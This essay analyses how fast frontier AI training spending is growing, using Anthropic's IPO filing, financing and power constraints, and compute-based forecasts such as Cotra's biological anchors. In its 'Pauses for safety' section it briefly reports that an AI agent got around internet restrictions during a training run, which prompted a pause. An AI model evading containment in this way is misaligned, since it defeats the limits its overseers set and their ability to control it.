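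The return to trend is much more doubtful. If training compute had grown fivefold per year, a model released eighteen months after GPT-4.5 would have used about eleven times as much. With at most 56% more chip-hours, each chip would have had to do at least seven times as much work per hour. Moving from the H100 to Blackwell provides a much smaller gain than that in the same number format.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

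In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. It contains the best available evidence on a leading developer's computing costs, though it divides them by accounting category rather than by model. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* combined its own estimates with the filing's figures.

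| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14× |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4× |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

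The last row is what remains after subtracting the two rows above it. It grew faster than the total, from about half of Anthropic's compute spending to about two thirds. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which supports this growth. Subtracting $1.2 billion for the first half leaves $2.9 billion for the second, so the figure roughly doubled each half-year, from $1.2 billion to $2.9 billion to $5.9 billion. The press figure may not cover exactly the same costs.

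At Anthropic, the cost of serving customers grew more slowly than other costs, so it probably does not explain the slow growth of training runs there. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 revenue was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high. Part of the reason is that Anthropic did not have enough chips to meet demand. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could not add chips as fast as sales grew. Even with customers waiting, it used most of its compute for other purposes, presumably because it expected research to earn more in the long run. The filing does not disclose how Anthropic decides to divide its compute.

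It also does not separate training from research or internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the published figures do not include the cost of any single model. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If they took the same share of the remainder, the final runs for all the models Anthropic trained in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $570 million in total. This gives only a sense of scale, because the share comes from a different company two years earlier.

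### Inference inside and outside the company

OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction. If its compute budget for 2026 is triple that of 2025, it spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025. Subtracting the projected $9 billion for R&D leaves about $8 billion, mostly for inference, compared with $1.8 billion in 2024. The R&D share would then have fallen from 74% to a little over half. These shares are rough because they combine an early projection with a later, rounded total, but other figures make the total plausible. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 as $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. It also gives revenue of $13.07 billion, about 3.5 times that of 2024, so we would expect a large increase in the cost of serving customers.

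Inference is therefore a good explanation for part of the gap at OpenAI, but a poor one at Anthropic unless it includes the company's own use of its models. Employees now run coding agents, programs that use a model to write and test software over many steps, and this takes the same kind of computing as serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. The estimate describes a short period, since doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase. Customer prices also overstate what the work costs OpenAI.

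Internal use may keep growing because the companies want models to do more of their research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. A developer with this plan could spend far more on research without training a larger model, because the extra money would pay for existing models to design experiments and write code.

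### Choosing what to measure

The known costs of record training runs suggest that spending has roughly doubled each year since 2023 at cloud prices, but Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold in one year. Estimating spending on AI improvement from record runs alone would miss most of that increase. It would also understate the level of spending, since OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about 13 times as much as the final run of GPT-4.5.

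Company totals far exceed the cost of any one model. Anthropic's $8.95 billion paid for several models, experiments for later ones and all of Claude's answers to customers. The total can't be divided cleanly among models, because one experiment can improve all the models that follow it. Applying OpenAI's 2024 ratio of R&D to final runs would raise the earlier estimate for all the computing behind Grok 4 from about $1.1 billion to $5 billion, but that figure would include research that also benefits later models.

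Synthetic data makes even the compute of one run hard to define. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute could reasonably include the compute used to generate that data, or even part of the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI raises this problem but does not settle it. A developer that shifts work from the final run to data preparation can make the run look cheaper even if its total spending does not fall.

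The cost of the final run is still the right measure for someone who already knows how to train a model and wants to copy it, while R&D spending is closer to the cost of working out how to train it. If final runs always took the same share of R&D spending, both would grow at the same rate. Nobody has published that share for the same company in two different years. Denain and Wu hoped in March 2026 that stock-market filings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply better data, but the figures from Anthropic's filing are not detailed enough to calculate the share.

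## Can training spending keep growing at this rate?

The largest known training run of mid-2025 cost about $500 million. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold per year, it will reach $40 billion in mid-2030. At 3.5-fold, the highest published rate, it will reach $263 billion. A leading developer could plausibly pay $40 billion if its revenue doubled every year until then, but $263 billion seems unaffordable unless AI transforms the economy first.

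### Where the two growth rates lead

| Cost of the largest run | At 2.4× per year | At 3.5× per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Mid-2026 | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Mid-2027 | $2.9 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Mid-2028 | $6.9 billion | $21 billion |
| Mid-2029 | $17 billion | $75 billion |
| Mid-2030 | $40 billion | $263 billion |

Spending may already have fallen behind both paths, since GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, cost at most $1.0 billion by the press estimate.

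The next table compares the 2030 figures with the economy of 2026. The sales figure comes from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and the capital spending figure is the Wall Street consensus that The Next Web (2026) reported in July. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) equates nearly $1 trillion with 3% of US GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion.

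| Compared with | $40 billion run | $263 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual sales, $105 billion | 38% | 250% |
| Capital spending on AI in 2026, $730 billion | 5% | 36% |
| US GDP, $33 trillion | 0.1% | 0.8% |

These percentages understate what a developer would have to spend, because it also needs compute for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI's largest training run took about 6% of its compute spending in 2024. At that share, a company that trains a $40 billion model would spend almost $700 billion a year on compute, and one that trains a $263 billion model would spend $4.5 trillion, or about 14% of US GDP.

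The largest run's share of the total can change, however. If a company raised it from 1.5%, roughly Astra's share at OpenAI, to 15%, its largest run could grow tenfold with no increase in the total. That would allow 2.6 years of growth at the slower rate or 1.8 years at the faster one. But the company would have to take chips from research and customers, and companies have recently been doing the opposite.

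### Revenue

Sales have so far grown at least as fast as compute bills, which rise about fourfold per year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026. (The sum is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own cut.)

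Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a $567 million loss in the third, even though revenue reached $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue had risen 47% in three months, while compute spending rose about 75%, to nearly $10 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell from $2.08 to about $1.70. Tom's Hardware explains that Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds its long-term contracts, and that this usually costs more per unit. Fast sales growth can therefore raise the price a company pays for each unit of compute.

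Suppose that in 2030 a company spends 59% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in that quarter, and puts 6% of that spending into its largest training run. A $40 billion run would then require revenue of about $1.2 trillion a year. To reach that, Anthropic would have to double its sales every year from the current annual rate of $68 billion, and would end up with almost 1.5 times Amazon's current sales. A $263 billion run would require $7.7 trillion a year, or 3.4-fold growth every year.

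Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter, so doubling looks modest by comparison, but sustaining it for four years would be harder. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and then threefold in 2024 (You and Bye). Coding agents may have caused a similar burst in 2026, and growth may already have slowed within the year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again.

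Whether such bursts continue depends on why customers are paying more. If more people are adopting models of roughly constant ability, growth will slow once most potential users have them. If each more capable model opens a new market, as You and Bye think possible, growth has no obvious limit below the size of the whole economy. They calculate that tripling every year would bring frontier AI to the size of today's world economy in about six years, but they do not consider this a reasonable forecast.

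### Borrowing against future sales

A developer can build a data centre before it has the cash if somebody will lend against its future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this with Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

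Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can take the chips, and Broadcom covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion is for five data centres. Google has promised to cover part of the losses on that debt if Anthropic's landlord, Fluidstack, stops paying its own rent.

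Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The $4.5 billion supports this, since investors lent it relying only on Anthropic's payments and the chips. But that is only 13% of the loan for the chips, and the rest depends on Broadcom's credit. The lenders and Broadcom want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price and with the same share guaranteed, that would mean about $690 billion of debt and up to $600 billion of guarantees.

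The companies that sell or guarantee the computing are running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses generate before investment. Since 2023, spending had grown about 70% per year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the trends at a different date moved this estimate by only about three months either way.

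Capital spending at the four largest cloud companies overtook their operating cash flow on schedule. CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) reports that the gap was $25 billion in the third quarter. Spending had risen 108% in a year, while cash flow had risen only 10%. Epoch AI's trend projected that Meta's spending would exceed its operating cash flow in late 2027, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it had already done so by October 2026.

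A company can have a shortfall of this kind and still make a profit, because it pays for a data centre at once but deducts the cost from profits over many years. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) notes that Amazon earned $20.7 billion in the same quarter. Companies can also raise money by selling shares and bonds. By June, the five had raised $255 billion this way in 2026, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026), more than twice the total for 2025.

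The trend becomes much harder to finance if it continues. If capital spending equals cash from operations in late 2026, two more years at these rates would leave operations covering only about half of capital spending. Spending would then be about $2.1 trillion a year, and outside investors would have to supply roughly $1 trillion of it. The Information already calls capital the primary bottleneck in its account of a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. That may be truer of such companies than of Google or Anthropic, which have more ways to raise money.

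Epoch AI's two findings are compatible because a lender's risk depends on who guarantees the loan. Anthropic can borrow cheaply because Google and Broadcom guarantee its debt, but a guarantee reassures lenders less when the guarantor is also borrowing heavily.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes fears that returns will not justify the spending and the debt. Even so, Anthropic raised over $107 billion from its listing and an accompanying private share sale. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stock rose on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. Investors were therefore still willing to fund the fastest-growing developer. About a quarter of the money, $26 billion, came from companies that sell to Anthropic and will get some of it back,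 such as Google, Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute contracts range from $276 billion to $901 billion because they count different things. The smallest, in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), covers only what Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses their computers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports the largest, which is Anthropic's own total from its 10 November filing. A Reuters figure falls between them, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains it. Sums by Tom's Hardware and by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also fall in between.

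| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($45 billion) | Sean |
| At least $518 billion | Spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus; Anthropic must pay about 80% of it in any case | Reuters, in IBTimes UK |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion for capacity arriving in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
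| $782–807 billion | Nine deals named in the October prospectus, some at their maximum value | Tom's Hardware |
| $901 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, through 2045 | Observer |

Tom's Hardware includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, the owner of the Colossus data centres, although Anthropic can end that deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Forlini's sum leaves the deal out, that would explain half of the gap between the two sums. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which is probably a mistake. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at about $55 billion on that date and $266 billion six months later, so Anthropic seems to have signed most of the contracts during 2026.

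The payment schedule matters more to the growth of spending than the total does. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The roughly $105 billion it raised for itself would cover payments at that rate for about a year and a half. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after September 2027.

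Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its contracts provide for rapid growth in the next year and much slower growth after that. It will presumably sign more, because companies rarely commit fully four years ahead. But a $40 billion run would take about a third of a $117 billion compute budget. If the largest run took 6% of that budget, as OpenAI's did in 2024, it would cost about $7 billion.

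### Data centres, memory and power

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's list of financial findings. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and The Information quotes Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, giving a figure of $50 billion. When Epoch AI spreads the construction cost over the life of the equipment and includes a return for investors, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. That total would be about $13 billion if the servers lasted three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

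A gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $2.1 billion for three months. A three-month run costing $40 billion would need about 19 gigawatts, and one costing $263 billion would need about 124. The data centres OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 totalled 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, so the larger run would account for most of that demand. Doubling the length of a run would halve the power needed but delay the model.

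Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build, so a company that wants to start a training run in mid-2030 has to begin building in the spring of 2028. It would have to order the machine before it knew how well the models in between had worked. On the slower path, the run would cost six times as much as any so far, and on the faster path, fourteen times as much.

Shortages can also raise spending without adding much computing power. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024. According to the investment bank Jefferies, tight supply has given the three remaining makers of such memory unprecedented power over prices (New Kerala, *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If prices keep rising, the cost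 of the largest training run could stay on trend while its compute falls below trend.

Electricity may be the slowest input to expand. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Political hostility to data centres could add to the delays, and it arguably helped the Democrats win the November midterm elections, according to The Korea Times. Developers can still spread a training run over several sites or generate their own power, at a higher cost, so these limits don't set a firm ceiling on the size of a single run.

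### Pauses for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 for reasons unrelated to money. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused tool-using training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

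Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. When its shares began trading ten days later, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Pauses can delay a large training run, but they save little money while the contracts require payment for unused chips. Anthropic's compute spending rose sharply in the same quarter as its pause.

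### Will growth slow before 2030?

Epoch AI bases its argument for a slowdown on the leading developers' share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% at the end of 2025. Their computing power was growing roughly fourfold per year, while the world's was growing threefold. If both rates continued from a 20% share, the two companies would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Once they had most of the world's AI computing power, theirs could no longer grow much faster than the total.

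After that, fourfold growth would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. If spending starts at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI suggests, doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Even at the recent growth rate of 70% a year, it would rise from $730 billion in 2026 to about $6 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

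This is a strong argument against fourfold growth in compute through 2030, but a weaker one against 2.4-fold growth in the cost of the largest run. That run takes such a small part of a developer's budget that its cost could keep growing for years after the budget's growth slowed. Even if capital spending stopped growing, companies would still add new and better chips to the ones they have, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029.

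The case against any slowdown depends on revenue. If every new generation of models opens another large market, higher sales can pay for larger data centres, which can train still better models. The record since 2023 is consistent with this, and lenders have been persuaded enough to lend tens of billions of dollars. But the cycle would have to continue at a much larger scale. Combined sales of $105 billion could triple by taking a small part of what businesses now spend on software and office work. Tripling sales from $1 trillion would require AI to replace or create economic activity worth several percent of US GDP within a year.

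Signed contracts and recent share sales already provide most of the money for rapid growth through 2027. Spending in 2029 and 2030 depends on decisions companies will make in 2027 and 2028, when they will know whether their revenue is still doubling. The slower path to $40 billion is possible if revenue is still doubling or if developers put a larger share of their computing into one run. The faster path requires both, and probably an economy that is already growing much faster than today's.

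## What do spending trends imply for compute-based forecasts of advanced AI?

Some of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI depend on how fast training budgets grow. In the most influential one, published in 2020, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, about twice the cost of the largest known run. An error of that size moves the forecast date by less than a year, and Cotra's assumption about algorithms turned out to matter much more.

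### How such a forecast works

A compute-based forecast estimates how much training compute an advanced system would need, then works out when a developer could afford it. Larger budgets, cheaper chips and better training methods all bring that date closer, and their effects multiply:

effective compute = spending on the run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in a base year. It rises to 2 when developers can reach the same result with half the operations, so each operation then counts double toward effective compute. The forecaster compares effective compute with the requirement, which is the number of operations that training the advanced system would take with the base year's methods. Nobody knows the requirement, so forecasters spread probability over a wide range of values. The chance that someone can afford to train the system by a given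 year is the share of that probability below the year's effective compute.

Because the growth rates multiply too, the waiting time for any given increase is:

years = ln(increase needed) ÷ [ln(growth in spending) + ln(growth in operations per dollar) + ln(growth in efficiency)]

Suppose an advanced system needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the largest existing run. Suppose also that operations per dollar grow 1.49-fold per year, as Epoch AI found for recent chips, and that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold per year. If spending grows 3.5-fold per year, effective compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 15.6-fold per year and reaches the target in 2.5 years. The threefold rate is an assumption, since published estimates range from about 2-fold to 10-fold per year and Cotra used about 1.3-fold. The table shows how the waiting time changes with this rate.

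| Growth in spending per year | Efficiency grows 1.3× | Efficiency grows 3× | Efficiency grows 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 3.6 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.4× | 4.5 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Doubles every two years | 6.9 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| None | 10.4 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

Spending growth affects forecasts less when algorithms improve quickly. If spending stays flat instead of growing 3.5-fold per year, the forecast arrival of advanced AI moves back almost seven years when algorithmic efficiency grows 1.3-fold per year, about two years when it grows threefold, and ten months when it grows tenfold.

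### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she explains that AI is transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

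To estimate the requirement, Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence. But "training" a brain can mean several things, so she made six estimates, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives their medians:

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
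| Short-horizon network | A network with the brain's processing power, learning from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Medium-horizon network | As for the short horizon, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
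| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A language model gets that feedback after every token, but a model learning to run research projects might get it only at the end of each project, so each piece of feedback would take far more computation. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

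She gave the three network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The last 10% covered the possibility that all six were far too low. Together with her estimates of affordability, these weights gave an 8% chance that someone could train a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

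Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency has tripled every year since mid-2020, the same result would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor, although Grok 4 has not transformed the economy. It is roughly a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor. By the table of waiting times, the largest run would reach the short-horizon anchor around the start of 2028 with 3.5-fold growth in spending, and around the start of 2030 without growth. It would reach the medium-horizon anchor between 2030 and late 2033.

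These dates are only as reliable as the anchors and the assumed efficiency gain. If efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, Grok 4's effective training compute is 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is short of the lifetime anchor. Choosing between two plausible efficiency rates changes that figure by a factor of 65, far more than any dispute about what Grok 4 cost.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* estimates the requirement another way, starting from the test scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions. It relates the scores to each model's loss, then uses OpenAI's scaling law to estimate how large a model would need to be for near-perfect scores. In Cotra's framework, a model needs about the same number of parameters for long tasks as for short ones, so this size can replace the comparison with the brain. The tests are the weak point because a model could score almost perfectly on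 them and still be much worse than people at planning or science.

### Cotra's spending path and the record

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the report's passages on spending. Cotra expected the cost of the largest run to double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025. It would then double about every two years, to $100 billion in 2040, and finally level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which would itself grow 3% per year. (Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes a doubling time of nearly 2.3 years, and Hadshar's own comparison uses 2.5.)

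Cotra based the $100 billion on what a large company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash. She thought such a company might also borrow 10–50% of its market value for a project this promising, which would add $100–500 billion. A project could then cost hundreds of billions by 2040, and she expected the final training run to take between a tenth and a half of that. She based the ceiling of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost 3.6% over its four peak years.

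| Date | Cotra's path | Largest known run | Path divided by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | At least $20 million | $1.9 million amortized, $4.3 million at cloud prices (GPT-3) | 5–11 |
| End of 2021 | At least $80 million | $4 million amortized, $6.4 million at cloud prices (Megatron-Turing NLG) | 13–20 |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million by either method (Grok 4) | 2 |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $540 million to $1.0 billion at cloud prices (GPT-6 Astra) | 1.4–2.6 |

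By the end of 2021, Cotra's spending forecast looked far too steep. Four years later it was within a factor of two of the known record, and most cost estimates are no more precise than that. Her figures are in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation widens the 2025 gap to a factor of about 2.5. But she was forecasting all runs, including secret ones, and guessed that the largest unpublished run of 2020 was already two to eight times the size of the largest published one. The known record is therefore only a lower bound on the spending she was trying to forecast.

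Cotra's forecast is not very sensitive to errors of this size. At the growth rates she assumed after 2025, a developer with half the expected budget catches up in about nine months. If efficiency triples and chips improve 1.49-fold each year, the developer catches up in less than five months.

If spending grows 2.4-fold per year, a training run would cost $40 billion in mid-2030, compared with about $5.7 billion on Cotra's path. If efficiency also triples each year, a company on Cotra's path would reach the same effective compute only about a year later.

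### What changed in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from the 15% she gave in 2020) and 60% by 2050.

Cotra brought her date forward mostly because she lowered her estimate of what the first transformative model would have to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop the rest. Programming also gives fast feedback, which made the shorter horizons more plausible. Spending was not a reason for the earlier date. Technology shares had fallen sharply, and she now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 slightly less likely.

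She also corrected an error in the price of compute. The report had used the V100 as its reference chip, but the A100 gave two to three times as much computing per dollar. The rental price she had used was also two to three times what large companies paid, and their utilization had risen from about a third to about a half. Together, these corrections raised her estimate of the compute a dollar could buy in 2020 almost tenfold. At her growth rates, that alone equals about two and a half years of growth, more than three times the effect of halving the 2025 budget.

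The Chinchilla result, by contrast, raised Cotra's estimate of the compute required. She had set the size of the model by comparison with the brain and used OpenAI's scaling law to work out how much data it would need, and DeepMind's law called for more data at that size. In the comments on the update, one reader objected that a discovery that makes training cheaper can't be a reason to expect AI later, since developers could still use the old method. Another replied that a better method brings the date forward if the forecaster is aiming for a certain loss, but moves it back if the aim is a model of a certain size trained in the best way. The objection seems right to me as a matter of economics, because a developer wants a capable model and doesn't care how many parameters it has.

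### Two readings of the slow start

Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the pause after GPT-3. Some took it as evidence that research budgets rise slowly, so compute-based forecasts should move later. Others thought it left an overhang of unspent money, as Jones had argued, so advanced AI could arrive suddenly and early.

The first reading was common by 2022. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* had already forecast that budgets would rise only gradually towards $1 billion. In January 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 1.6-fold per year since 2015, compared with 3.1-fold for all notable systems. Its best guess was that the largest run would cost $380 million in 2025 and that this cost would then grow 1.6-fold per year, reaching 1% of US GDP in 2040. Under the 3.1-fold trend, it would reach that level in 2032.

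Compute-based forecasts of advanced AI can change substantially with the assumed growth in spending. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, how much the most expensive training run would cost. Their median forecast was $35 million for 2024, and their forecasts for later years implied that this cost would double every 8.4 years. One team argued that costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". When Hadshar put the tournament's medians for spending, chips and algorithms into Cotra's model, the forecast date of transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth was the largest single cause of the difference.

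Spending soon outpaced the slow-growth forecast. GPT-4 came out less than five months after the tournament closed, at an estimated cost of $40 million amortized or $79 million at cloud prices. Epoch AI's trend for the largest systems had reached $80 million only at the start of 2030. If costs had grown 1.6-fold per year from GPT-3.5's $5 million, the largest training run of July 2025 would have cost about $17 million, compared with $490 million for Grok 4. Epoch AI's best guess for 2025 was much more accurate than the trend because it allowed for an initial rapid catch-up in spending.

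The overhang reading was more accurate about what companies could afford than about how fast they would act. GPT-4 was a real jump in size, but it only returned the largest training run to its long-term trend. After ChatGPT, every large technology company knew what these models could do and had the money for a run a hundred times larger, yet the size of the largest run grew only 24-fold in 28 months. Companies had to wait for chips and data centers, and they used most of that capacity for other purposes.

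AI companies still have something like a compute overhang, since their largest training runs use so little of their compute. But unlike in 2020, the rest of their chips are already in use, so a sudden jump in the size of training runs would mean taking chips from researchers and customers.

A government could also cause a sudden jump in training compute. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, Epoch AI calculates that investing $244 billion a year, equal to the Apollo program's peak share of GDP, for three years would allow a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 5,700 times GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI rounds up to 10,000. But the run would come only about two years ahead of the existing trend, because spending is already growing so fast.

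### Models that let spending respond to progress

Cotra's report fixed the growth of spending in advance. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which investment speeds up once AI can do a noticeable share of human work, and in which AI also helps improve chips and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of these forecasts, these changes moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

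In a 2025 report card, John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of compute, but they had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold per year, while Epoch AI estimated threefold growth. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold per year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of that error on a logarithmic scale. (Cotra's own rates after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.4-fold per year.) When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast date for advanced AI moved to 2030.

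Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her report. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a goal nobody has reached. Astral Codex Ten argues that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. The threefold figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1-fold, which with the same data gives 7.6-fold growth in effective compute, still twice the models' forecast.

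Critics of the 2020 report had mostly focused on other issues. Nostalgebraist argued that it largely restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a new kind of AI would make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither problem explains the error so far. It gives more credit to Marius Hobbhahn's objection that the model used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used ranges, her forecast would have given more weight to early dates.

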